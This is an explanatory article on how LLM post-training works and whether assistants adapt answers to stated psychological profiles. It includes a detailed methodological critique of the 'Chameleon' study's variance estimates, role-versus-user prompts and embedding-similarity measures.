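# Do aligned language models adapt their answers to stated psychological profiles?

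## How assistants are trained and how a psychological profile reaches them

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The text a model receives is called its prompt, and it can include a description of a person as well as a question. Developers add such descriptions to suit answers to the individual user, and social scientists add them so that a model will answer a survey as a particular respondent might. A psychological profile is a description that covers personality, mood or motivation. Researchers disagree about how much a profile changes a model's answers, and about whether the training that makes a model a helpful assistant weakens the profile's effect.

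A user might ask, "How should I prepare for the talk I'm giving tomorrow?" One prompt adds that the user is anxious and doubts whether they are up to it. Another adds that the user is confident and has given many talks. Much of the advice should be the same in both cases, such as to practise, know the main points and sleep. An assistant that adapts would change the rest. It might briefly reassure the anxious user, suggest one or two things to do tonight, and say that this is enough. It could skip the reassurance for the confident user and might add a paragraph on handling hostile questions. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a student called John, who writes to a professor once in a panic and once in high spirits. A good professor gives John the same information both times, but reassures him first when he is panicking.

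Current models can easily write in a blunt or a warm manner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train assistants, prints two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply recommends practice and sleep and tells the user to stop overthinking. The warm one calls the stress a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run. It is uncertain whether a stated profile makes a model choose the right manner, and the answer depends partly on how the model acquired its usual manner.

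### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of web pages, code and conversations. The resulting base model continues documents and has no settled habit of answering questions. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

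Those documents have every kind of author, so a base model can write in many voices. It can continue a frightened person's forum post as readily as a manual. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as learning to simulate diverse characters, and argues that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is a theory with some experimental evidence behind it.

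Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, much as it learned to predict web pages. The model picks up the question-and-answer format and begins to sound like an assistant. Tülu 3 405B, which went through SFT and further stages, completes the same line about 2006 with two sentences, stating that Bush was president and giving the dates of his two terms.

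SFT needs someone to write the right answer. This is hard for tone, because there is no single right way to steady a nervous speaker. But most people can say which of two attempts they prefer. To collect preference data, labelers are shown two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they think is best. Labelers may differ from the people who will use the model, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labelers among the limits of training on their choices.

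Developers train a reward model on the preference data, usually starting from the SFT model. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model outputs one number, which is higher for the kind of answer that labelers preferred. It can then score answers that no person has read.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. While SFT trains the model towards a particular text one token at a time, RLHF works on whole answers and can discourage a manner that labelers disliked as well as encourage one that they liked. The score only approximates what people want, and optimising it too far causes faults such as needlessly long answers. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how a model's values change during post-training, explains that developers therefore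 penalise the model for changing too much from its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) serves the same purpose but trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without using a separate reward model or generating new answers during training. Its inventors posted the method in May 2023. According to Lambert, it caught on late that year, once developers found that it needed smaller training steps.

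When people talk about alignment training, they usually mean RLHF and DPO. Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but RLHF and DPO matter most for psychological profiles. Lambert holds that preference training largely concerns style, and one would expect answers to the anxious user and the confident one to differ in style. Preference training also gives the model a default style, and Lambert credits RLHF with the warm, engaging answers that people now expect. A model may well give the anxious user a kind answer even if the profile had no effect, so the answer to the confident user could be better evidence of whether the model adapts.

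### Describing the user and assigning a role

A profile can enter a prompt in two ways that look much alike on the page. A user profile describes the person the model is talking to:

> The user is anxious and doubts their own judgement. They ask: How should I prepare for the talk I'm giving tomorrow?

A role profile describes the person the model is to be:

> You are an anxious person who doubts your own judgement. Someone asks: How do you prepare the night before a talk?

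If the profile describes the user, the model should give a calm and useful reply, but if it describes a role for the model to play, the model should say something like "I lay awake until two, going over the opening sentence." Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, divided a large literature the same way, into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalisation, where it belongs to the user. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) tested both forms in the same way, with prompts such as "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a fireman".

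Role profiles come in several forms. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes between a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person instruction ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and an interview transcript that the model continues in the interviewee's voice. In the third-person form, the model's task is to answer about someone, which differs slightly from answering as that person.

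A model that uses a user profile well may still do poorly with a role profile. With a user profile, the model has to remain the assistant, work out what such a person needs, and change only what serves that need, but with a role profile it has to drop the assistant's manner and imitate the person, including their doubts. If Marks and colleagues are right about the Assistant character, playing the role means leaving the character that post-training selected.

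In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how often models slip back into the assistant role. They told assistant models to play a human user who has asked a multiple-choice question. The other party then claimed not to know the answer and asked the user for it. A user who really wanted help would not supply it, so the researchers counted every attempt to answer as a lapse. Across 2,000 questions, GPT-4o stayed in role 39% of the time, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 80%, and two Llama assistants 63% and 78%. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained from a base model on the users' side of real conversations stayed in role 94% of the time.

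Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users. They base this broad claim on a handful of models that were already ageing in 2025, and GPT-4o simulated users better than GPT-4o-mini on two of their six measures. The models were also asked to play only "a user", with no psychological profile. Still, the test is good evidence that skill at helping people does not automatically carry over to simulating them.

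A model that can imitate a type of person does not necessarily help that type of person well either. It might reproduce an anxious person's hedges and apologies perfectly, yet give an anxious user the same answer it gives everyone. The distinction matters in practice because developers increasingly train assistants against simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants trained with role-playing models to assistants trained with models built specifically to simulate users. Giving the role-playing models personas produced better assistants, but these still did worse than the ones trained with the specialized simulators.

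### Traits, states and the Big Five

Psychologists most often describe personality by the Big Five, dimensions on which everyone falls between low and high: openness (curiosity and willingness to entertain new ideas), conscientiousness (self-control and attention to detail), extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Some researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. A profile can state these scores as numbers. One that Harry and colleagues used gives neuroticism as 4.25 out of 5, labelled "high anxiety".

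A score like this normally describes a trait, a person's stable tendency across time and situations. A state is how the person is in one situation. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) explain in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* that states involve the same sorts of feeling, thought and behaviour as traits, but over a shorter time. Anxiety can be a trait or a state. Saviola, Pappaianni and colleagues (2020) define state anxiety in *Trait and state anxiety are mapped differently in the human brain* as a passing reaction to an adverse situation, and trait anxiety as a more stable attribute.

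The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire, has 20 items on state anxiety and 20 on trait anxiety. *The effect of counseling with stress management approach on postpartum anxiety*, a clinical trial that used the inventory, gives examples of both. For the state item "I feel jittery", people rate how strongly it applies at that moment. For the trait item "I worry too much over something that really doesn't matter", they rate how often it applies, from almost never to almost always.

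A person's Big Five states vary a great deal from one moment to the next. Bauditz and colleagues cite earlier research that found intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 for these states, meaning that 18 to 33 percent of the variation was between people. The other 67 to 82 percent was within people, though that share includes measurement error. Extraversion fluctuates most and agreeableness comparatively little.

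Somebody with low trait anxiety can panic the night before a talk and want calming down, while somebody with high trait anxiety may write on a good day and find reassurance patronising. "The user is anxious" could describe how the person feels now or how they usually feel. If a model responds to one meaning when the person meant the other, it will sometimes give a poor answer.

### Sensitivity and adaptation

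Sensitivity is any change in the answer that the stated profile causes, good or bad. Adaptation is a change that fits the profile. Suppose the prompt describes an anxious user, and the model answers the question about tomorrow's talk by warning that the projector may fail, the audience may be hostile and there may be too little time left to prepare. Sensitivity is high because the profile has changed the answer a lot, but the answer is worse than the one a model would give with no profile.

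When Harry and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to be a distressed person, it produced a reply like "I'm not sure... I worry about what might happen... Am I overthinking this?" That reply fits a role profile, which describes the person the model should play. The same reply to a distressed user would be a failure, but a measure of only how much two texts differ would score it the same in both cases.

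Even if a profile improves an answer, the improvement may have nothing to do with the profile's content. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing a user profile at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The profile listed the user's readiness, flow (focus and momentum) and stability as percentages and included an instruction to adapt. In half the comparisons, it also included explicit guidance on how to respond. Human raters compared these answers with answers written without a profile and with answers written under a profile of the wrong state.

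Across four models released in 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, raters tended to prefer answers written with the correct profile to answers written with none, and in three of eight comparisons the preference was larger than chance would explain. No model showed such an advantage when the correct profile was compared with a wrong one. The benefit could have come from the general instruction to adapt, with the percentages in the profile contributing little or nothing. The study may also have been too small to tell, since each comparison had only about 30 pairs of answers per model. Area 2 AI, the company that ran the study, also developed the profile format. The study's design is more valuable than its result, because comparing the correct profile with a wrong one changes only the description of the person, which makes it a much harder test than a comparison with no profile.

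Whether models adapt to stated psychological profiles is a separate question from whether alignment training reduces adaptation. In January 2026, Harry and colleagues concluded that models do not adapt. They suggested that such training reduces adaptation because heavy alignment training gives a model a "persona rigidity" that overrides the profile. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives this suggestion some independent support. It compared base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that require steerability, such as predicting one person's opinions from examples in the prompt. Post-training lowered accuracy far more often than it raised it.

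However, predicting a person's opinions is very different from helping that person prepare a talk, and a model can become less sensitive to profiles without adapting less well to the people they describe. A base model may change its answers with every profile and still suit none of those people, so training that reduced these changes might not make the answers any less useful to them.

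## The Chameleon study and its claim that models ignore psychological state

Harry and colleagues released their study in January 2026 and published it that July in *Findings of the ACL*, a companion to the proceedings of a leading language technology conference. They argue that people express very different psychological states from one situation to the next, and they conclude that models are "state-blind", meaning that the models do not adapt to a stated profile. They base the first claim on a dataset named Chameleon and the second on an experiment with profiles drawn from it.

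### How the researchers built the dataset

A researcher has to observe the same people more than once to separate trait from state. Harry and colleagues used a public collection of about 3.8 million Reddit posts from 2006 to 2016. They found users who had written in at least three subreddits, Reddit's topic communities, and randomly chose three posts from each. This gave them 5,001 posts by 1,667 users in 645 subreddits. Each post has at least 50 words, and the median length is 186 words. Nearly a third of the posts come from AskReddit, a general discussion forum, and another 923 from a forum about relationships. Smaller numbers come from forums on depression, suicide and personal finance.

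OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires for these users, who answered none themselves. It answered 171 items as if it were the person who had written the post, and did so separately for two kinds of evidence. The first was the output of SEANCE, a program that matches the words of a post against published dictionaries and computes 254 scores for things like negative feeling or social language. For the second, GPT-4o used a tool called LangExtract to pick out revealing passages and explain what they suggested about the writer.

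The items make up 26 scales. Five measure the Big Five personality traits, ten measure values such as tradition, power and benevolence, five measure motivation and psychological needs, and six measure willingness to take different kinds of risk. The researchers standardised the two sets of scores and averaged them. GPT-4o had to answer every item for every post, so a user who wrote 186 words about a break-up also received a score for gambling. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that the scores capture how people present themselves in a post, which may differ from how they feel or would describe themselves.

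### How much of the variation lies between people

The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between people, is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between people and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among one person's own scores. If every user scored the same in all three posts, but users differed from each other, the intraclass correlation would be 1. If a user's three posts resembled each other no more than posts by strangers do, it would be 0.

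Harry and colleagues report an average of .26 for the SEANCE scores, .28 for the LangExtract scores and .27 for the two combined. They conclude that 26 to 28 percent of the variation lies between people and that the other 72 to 74 percent reflects psychological state. The combined figures vary little by scale, from .252 for neuroticism to .299 for universalism, a concern for fairness and for people in general.

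However, the within-person part includes measurement error as well as real change. If GPT-4o misjudges one of a user's posts, the user's scores vary just as they would if the user's mood had changed. *Do We Overestimate the Within-Variability?* (Wilms, Lanwehr and Kastenmüller, 2020) proves that measurement error inflates the within-person variance, leaves a properly estimated between-person variance unchanged, and so lowers the intraclass correlation. A low intraclass correlation can therefore mean that people change a lot or that the instrument is poor.

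There is also a question about how Harry and colleagues estimated the between-person part. Suppose GPT-4o's scores were random numbers that carried no information about the users. Each user's three scores would still have an average, and by luck those averages would differ from user to user. An average of three independent random numbers has a third of the variance of a single one. Anyone who took the variance of the users' averages as the between-person variance, and the variance around those averages as the within-person variance, would get

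$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = .25$$

from pure noise.

The usual method avoids this by subtracting the within-person variance, divided by the number of observations per person, from the variance of the averages, as Wilms and colleagues describe. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) derives in detail the standard formula for a one-way random-effects model, which includes the same subtraction. The formula gives about zero on random numbers.

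Without the subtraction, a true share of $\rho$ would appear in a three-post design as

$$\frac{1 + 2\rho}{4 - \rho}.$$

The reported average for the combined scores, .273, would then correspond to a true between-person share of about 4 percent. The lowest value for a single scale, .252, would correspond to less than half a percent, and the highest, .299, to between 8 and 9 percent.

Whether this applies depends on which calculation Harry and colleagues used, which their paper leaves unclear. They name a one-way random-effects model, and if they used its standard formula, the .273 stands. But the limitations they report describe the uncorrected calculation. They say that the variance of the users' averages includes sampling error, which inflates the between-person estimate, and that 26 percent is probably an upper bound.

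Two of the same researchers, Harry and Feng, reanalyzed the data in *Personas Are Not People* (November 2026). They describe the earlier figure of 72 to 74 percent as found "without removing measurement noise". Their bias-corrected estimate of the between-person share is about 1 percent, with an average of .013 across the Big Five scores from SEANCE. The formula above converts .013 to .257, which closely matches the January figure of .26 for the SEANCE scores. This suggests that the earlier study used that formula, though Harry and Feng do not say which one it used.

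A between-person share of 1 or 4 percent probably means that the instrument measures people badly. It implies almost no lasting difference between 1,667 people, although people plainly do differ in how outgoing or anxious they are. It is also far below the 18 to 33 percent that Bauditz and colleagues cite for Big Five states. Harry and colleagues say the smaller share helps the January argument, because if 26 percent is too high, then even more than 74 percent of the variation is within people. They would be right if the rest were all state.

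The two sets of scores support that reading. If GPT-4o could infer a user's real state from both SEANCE and LangExtract, a post that scored high on neuroticism with one should usually score high with the other. But the correlations averaged .06 across scales, and none exceeded .12. Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, but simple differences in calibration don't affect a correlation. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different numbers, yet their readings correlate perfectly. If the two sets of scores were equally good and their errors independent, a correlation of .06 would mean that they shared only about 6 percent of their variance. Averaging them would raise the share of variance due to this common signal to about 11 percent. GPT-4o also answered the questionnaires in both cases, which should have raised the agreement.

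Harry and colleagues put more weight on another correlation. For each post, they correlated the profile of 26 scores from SEANCE with the profile from LangExtract, and the correlation averaged .71. Their equation uses unstandardised scores, and the scales have very different typical levels. Most people value benevolence highly and dislike gambling, so even two different people's profiles would correlate. Comparing the SEANCE profile of one post with the LangExtract profile of another would show how much of the .71 is due to these typical levels.

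The Chameleon study also gives three reasons for thinking that the within-person variation is more than noise. One is that the intraclass correlation was so similar across 26 scales, where noise should have produced more scatter. But with 1,667 users, estimates computed from random numbers without the correction would also be similar, clustering around .25 with a standard deviation of about .01. Another is that SEANCE and LangExtract gave similar figures. This fails for the same reason, since the uncorrected calculation gives about .25 for any sufficiently noisy scores, whatever produced them.

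The remaining reason is better. Compared with posts in AskReddit, posts in the suicide forum scored higher on neuroticism and lower on competence, posts in the depression forum scored higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement. Harry and colleagues had predicted all five differences and found each of them with both SEANCE and LangExtract, so the scores contain some information. But an average over 40 or 50 posts can show a difference between forums even if the score for any single post is very unreliable, and some of the difference is due to topic, since people in a suicide forum write about distress.

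Harry and colleagues tried to rule out effects of topic and forum style by subtracting each subreddit's average from its posts' scores. The average intraclass correlation fell only from .273 to .266. They take this as a sign of robustness, but if .25 is the floor, the correlation could not have fallen much further even if topic and forum style had large effects.

The Chameleon study also sorted the posts into six clusters. Each user had three posts, and 94.7 percent of users had posts in at least two clusters, while 50.7 percent had posts in three. If posts fell at random into six clusters of equal size, the figures would be 97.2 and 55.6 percent, and both would be lower if the clusters were unequal in size. The observed figures are therefore about what one would expect if a user's posts had almost nothing in common.

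People do change from one situation to another, and studies that question the same people repeatedly through the day show this much more directly. The Chameleon figure of 74 percent adds little to those studies and should not be quoted as the share of personality that depends on context. The experiment on language models does not depend on the figure, because it used the profiles only as prompt text.

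### Six profiles, three models and 127 questions

The profiles for that experiment came from the six clusters, which Harry and colleagues named Distressed-Vulnerable, Driven-Assertive, Self-Actualized, Supportive-Conventional, Nonconformist-Skeptical and Risk-Seeking-Detached. They wrote a card for each cluster, listing its Big Five scores with short descriptions, its three strongest values, and its scores for motivation and risk-taking. Each card ended with guidance on emotional expression, communication style and decisions.

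The cards differ less than their names suggest. The Self-Actualized card has a neuroticism score of 4.00, close to the 4.25 on the Distressed-Vulnerable card, although the paper describes the Self-Actualized type as psychologically secure. A score of 3.8 or more was supposed to add a description of a highly anxious person, so both cards should have contained it. Self-direction is also among the top three values on five of the six cards. A model that followed the cards faithfully would therefore have had reason to give some similar answers.

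Harry and colleagues took 77 of the questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, including one about whether family life suffers when women work full time. They wrote the other 50 themselves as everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that their haircut looks bad, confront someone who jumps a queue, or lend money to relatives who may not repay it. They intended the right answer to each dilemma to depend on the person's psychology.

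Each of three models answered every question once under each of the six profiles and once with no profile, giving 2,667 answers. The researchers then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They defined response similarity as the cosine between the embeddings of two answers to the same question. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

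| Model | Mean similarity across conditions | Mean deviation from the no-profile answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .768 | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | .819 | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .846 | 19.4% |

The deviation is 1 minus the similarity between a model's answers with and without a profile. Llama, the smallest of the three models, changed its answers most, and Alibaba's Qwen changed them least. The models' mean similarities differed by much more than chance would explain.

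Harry and colleagues call their finding "shallow persona detection". In their view, the models detected the profile, because the answers moved away from the no-profile answer, but made little use of its contents. As evidence, they compare the six profiles' average deviations, which range from .194 for Driven-Assertive to .219 for Self-Actualized. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ more than chance would make them, gave F = 2.18 and p = .054, just above the conventional significance threshold of .05.

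That test compares how far each profile moved the answers from the no-profile answer. We can infer this because the published averages and standard deviations, with 381 answers per profile (127 questions and three models), reproduce the value of 2.18. The result means that the six profiles moved the answers about equally far. They could still have moved them in different directions, so the answers for two profiles could differ more from each other than from the no-profile answer.

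The paper's appendix contains a more direct comparison. Driven-Assertive and Risk-Seeking-Detached had the most similar answers of any two profiles, with a similarity of .833, a deviation of .167. Adding a profile where there had been none changed an answer by .206 on average. So exchanging any profile for another changed the answers, on average, at least four-fifths as much as adding one did. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that distressed and driven people receive "essentially identical responses", although the scores alone cannot show how much of any change the profile caused.

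The analysis was also less sensitive than it could have been. The study used the same 127 questions for every profile, and some questions allow more varied answers than others. Comparing the profiles within each question would have removed that source of variation. The reproduced value of F implies that the test instead treated the answers as unrelated, which makes a real difference harder to detect. A p-value of .054 from such a test is weak evidence that no difference exists.

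The sample answers show how Llama responded under three profiles to a survey item stating that military strength is the best way to ensure peace. Its answer as the distressed person expressed worry, including about whether it was overthinking. As the driven person, it called the statement "a bit too simplistic for my taste" and wrote that true peace needed more nuanced solutions. Its answer as the nonconformist included laughter and rejected the idea entirely. The three answers have distinct voices, though the last two express much the same opinion. Harry and colleagues write that GPT-4o and Qwen gave answers with a similar structure under every profile, but they print examples only from Llama.

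The Chameleon study infers a trade-off between alignment training and psychological flexibility from the ranking of its three models. The researchers had expected a larger model to adapt more, but the smallest adapted most. They attribute this to the "persona rigidity" of heavily aligned models, among which they count GPT-4o, and cite earlier work in which RLHF made models' outputs less diverse. But they did not measure how much alignment training any of the models had received, and the most rigid model was Qwen, with GPT-4o in the middle. The models also come from three different companies and differ in size, data and training recipe, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of the ranking.

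### The prompts assigned a role

An appendix to the paper reproduces the prompts. In the experiment on answers, the system prompt began "You are a person with the following characteristics", followed by the card. It then instructed the model to respond authentically as this person and not to refer to the profile. The question came next as a user message, and the prompt contained no information about that user.

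These are role profiles, which describe a person for the model to play. In this experiment, each model played an anxious person answering somebody else, and none answered an anxious user. Yet Harry and colleagues draw conclusions about users, such as the panicking and the confident student in their example. They used a prompt that begins "The user has this psychological profile" only in a separate test of reward models.

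Six well-played roles should differ in manner and, on many of these questions, in opinion, while good answers to six users might differ only in tone and order. If GPT-4o gave similar answers in all six roles, it played them poorly, at least on opinion questions. The experiment provides no evidence on whether it would have calmed an anxious user. The questions also suit role-playing better than adapting to users. For example, "Is it wrong to eavesdrop on a conversation in public?" invites an opinion, but someone asking it doesn't obviously need comfort.

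Another problem with the word "state-blind" is that the experiment did not test states separately from traits. Harry and colleagues write in their abstract that models respond only to traits and ignore states. To show this, they would have needed to describe the same person in two situations and two different people in the same situation, and find that only changing the person affected the answers. But no prompts kept the person the same while changing the situation, and each card presented its scores as a person's characteristics, which is how one would normally describe traits.

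All three models also date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The experiment is therefore best read as evidence of how three older assistants played six roles.

### Fixed and context-dependent personas

Harry and Feng's November paper is about deliberate role-playing in synthetic populations, which are large sets of simulated people that companies and researchers use to test surveys, products or public messages before asking real people. Most such systems give each simulated person a fixed persona, a written description that stays the same in every situation. Harry and Feng argue that this makes simulated people too rigid. They propose a design in which the situation first determines which identity state, such as "parent" or "employee", the model acts out.

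They tested the idea on the Chameleon users with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model released in 2025. For each of a user's three subreddits, the model played the user about to write a post and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each Big Five trait described the way it was coming across at that moment. One version of the prompt contained a fixed five-sentence persona covering the user's values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Another added the name of the subreddit. The context-dependent version also included an identity state, which a program chose by combining the user's usual tendencies with a score for how well each state matched the subreddit.

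Harry and Feng then calculated what share of the variation in these ratings came from differences between people, and compared it with the same share for the scores of the real users' posts. A share near 1 means that each simulated person rated themselves almost identically every time.

| Trait | Reddit users | Fixed persona | Fixed persona and subreddit | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
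| Extraversion | .019 | .954 | .861 | .023 |
| Agreeableness | .009 | .933 | .891 | .574 |
| Conscientiousness | .022 | .901 | .800 | .585 |
| Neuroticism | −.007 | .828 | .596 | −.248 |
| Openness | .020 | .930 | .846 | .489 |
| Mean | .013 | .909 | .799 | .285 |

The 91 percent for fixed personas follows largely from the set-up. Those prompts did not mention the subreddit, so the model received the same text all three times and only random sampling could make its ratings differ. The 80 percent is more informative because the model was told which subreddit it was writing for and still rated itself much the same. Its ratings are rigid compared with the 18 to 33 percent from experience-sampling research, though people's momentary self-reports are not strictly comparable with a model's ratings.

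The real users' 1 percent is a poor target for a simulation. Harry and Feng's correction removes the inflation from averaging only three posts, but not the measurement error in the within-person part, as the proof by Wilms and colleagues shows. If GPT-4o's scores for the real posts are mostly noise, a simulation that captured every user perfectly and rated them consistently would come out well above 1 percent. So it is fairly safe to conclude that fixed personas vary too little, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

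The context-dependent design came closest to the target on all five traits, but it made large errors that are not visible in its average of 28.5 percent. It matched extraversion almost exactly, while its estimates for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness were 24 to 65 times too high. Its neuroticism estimate was strongly negative, which happens when one person's ratings differ from each other more than ratings of unrelated people would. A true share of variance cannot be negative, and counting this estimate as zero would raise the average to 33 percent.

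Harry and Feng also checked whether any version tracked how particular people reacted to particular forums, beyond what was typical of similar users. The average correlations with the real data were .026 for the fixed persona, .025 with the subreddit added and .004 for the context-dependent design. They calculate that their test could reliably detect only correlations of about .04 or more, so it cannot rank the three versions, but it does rule out correlations much larger than that.

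The Chameleon study gives a theoretical reason to expect fixed personas to fail here, supported by a proof. The proof assumes that the persona's writer knows nothing about how the person departs from the typical reactions of similar people, and that the situations in which the person appears reveal nothing about it either. The simulated behaviour then depends only on the persona, the situation and chance. None of these carries information about the person's own departures, so the covariance between the simulated and real departures is zero. If the persona or the situation does carry a little of this information, a small covariance becomes possible.

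The proof seems sound, but it is less clear that it favours the new design. The context-dependent version selects the identity state from the person's stable attributes and the situation, so its output also depends only on the situation, chance and fixed facts about the person. The same reasoning applies to it unless those fixed facts include how this particular person reacts.

A second test used a survey that Harry had published with other colleagues in March 2026, in which 829 Black adults in the United States each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. Compared with people who were neutral about the healthcare system, both those who trusted it and those who distrusted it responded less favourably to an advertisement about lowering their own blood pressure, relative to one about contributing to science. Harry and Feng tried to reproduce this pattern with 6,632 simulated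 respondents. The pattern consists of six negative estimates, one for each of three ratings in each of the two groups. Only three were statistically significant in the original survey, so the pattern itself is somewhat uncertain.

The fixed persona got the direction of five estimates right, but none after the researchers added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme. The context-dependent design got two right, where guessing would average three. Harry and Feng attribute its failure to the rule that selected the identity state. The rule made a state called Medical Skeptic more likely the less a respondent trusted the healthcare system, with a base probability of .70 for distrustful people, .35 for neutral people and .15 for trusting people. Because this probability only falls as trust rises, the rule could not make both distrustful and trusting people less favourable than neutral ones.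 Harry and Feng had revised the selection mechanism four times before it passed their internal checks, which suggests how much such a design depends on the judgement of whoever writes the states.

The model readily acted out a state once it had one. Among 479 simulated respondents who happened to answer both as a Medical Skeptic and in another state, the skeptical state lowered ratings by 1.2 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale. Fixed personas had a similarly strong effect. Respondents described in the prompt as distrustful, neutral or trusting rated the advertisements' appeal close to 2, 3 and 4 respectively, whatever the theme. Harry and Feng remark that ratings followed the stated trait almost mechanically.

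This is hard to reconcile with the January conclusion that models hardly distinguish one profile from another. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a newer model, and it gave a number, whereas the earlier models wrote free text. It also had one clear sentence about trust to act on, which was directly relevant to the advertisement. The earlier models were given a card with more than a dozen scores, most of them irrelevant to whether to tell a friend the truth about a haircut.

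## What response similarity can and cannot show

Harry and colleagues took high response similarity as a sign that a model had ignored the profile. That conclusion depends on what an embedding captures and on what the similarity score would have been if the profile had no effect.

### From two answers to one number

A sentence encoder is a small language model that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Harry and colleagues used Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, a free encoder with nearly 30 million downloads a month. It splits an answer into tokens, computes a vector for each token that reflects the surrounding words, and averages these vectors into a single embedding of 768 numbers.

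The cosine then compares two such vectors, $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text, and gave (3, 4) for one answer and (4, 3) for another. Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = .96. A third answer at (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0 with the first, because the two vectors are at right angles. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) would change neither result, because cosine depends only on direction.

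The encoder's training determines which texts get similar directions. Its developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a paper's title and abstract. The encoder had to pick out each text's partner from among randomly chosen alternatives. These alternatives are usually about something else, so recognising the subject is often enough to find the partner, and recognising the tone adds little.

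Sentence Transformers describes the encoder as meant for sentences and short paragraphs. By default, it cuts off everything after 384 word pieces, roughly 300 English words. If a long answer ended with a paragraph of reassurance, the score might not reflect that paragraph at all.

### What the encoder registers

The encoder is good at its main task, measuring similarity of meaning. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Its scores had a rank correlation of .83 with the human ratings.

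The encoder is much worse at distinguishing agreement from disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues also used it to score pairs of arguments from Kialo, a debating website. The scores for agreeing and opposing pairs had almost the same distribution, with a divergence of .004, where 0 means identical. When they searched politicians' tweets for the closest matches to "Abortion is healthcare", four of the top five tweets said that it was not. Further training on arguments reduced this weakness, raising the divergence to .44 with only a small loss on the original task, but Harry and colleagues used the encoder without such training.

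This is a serious problem for a study built on opinion questions and dilemmas. If a model told one person to lend money to a relative and another to refuse, the two answers could get about the same similarity score as two answers that agreed. Negation causes similar trouble in other encoders. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about a polar bear study and obesity with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Most of the encoders did not score the paraphrase much higher than the negation, though they should have.

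Similarity scores reflect tone only weakly. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) uses 96 datasets to test how well encoders capture style. One task is to put texts in the same stylistic order as a reference set, sometimes with a distracting text on the same topic. On this task, all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 14.6 out of 100, while StyleDistance, an encoder trained to represent style, scored 44.0. But they scored almost the same, 60.4 and 59.8, at judging whether two texts shared a label such as their author. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) also found that style affects how widely embeddings spread when the topic stays the same. Encoders like all-mpnet-base-v2 therefore capture some style along with content, and the similarity score does not show how much of each it reflects.

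Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that in some simple models the cosines between learned embeddings are arbitrary. Their result applies less directly to all-mpnet-base-v2, because its developers trained it on cosine similarity. Still, a score of .82 can mean different degrees of similarity in different encoders.

### The noise floor

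A chat model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The similarity between these repeated answers is the noise floor, and a profile has a detectable effect only if it lowers similarity below that level. Harry and colleagues collected one answer per question and condition, so they could not measure the noise floor. They tested their similarities against 1, the score of two identical texts, and found a large difference (t = −51.12), but almost any set of randomly sampled answers would also differ from 1 on that test.

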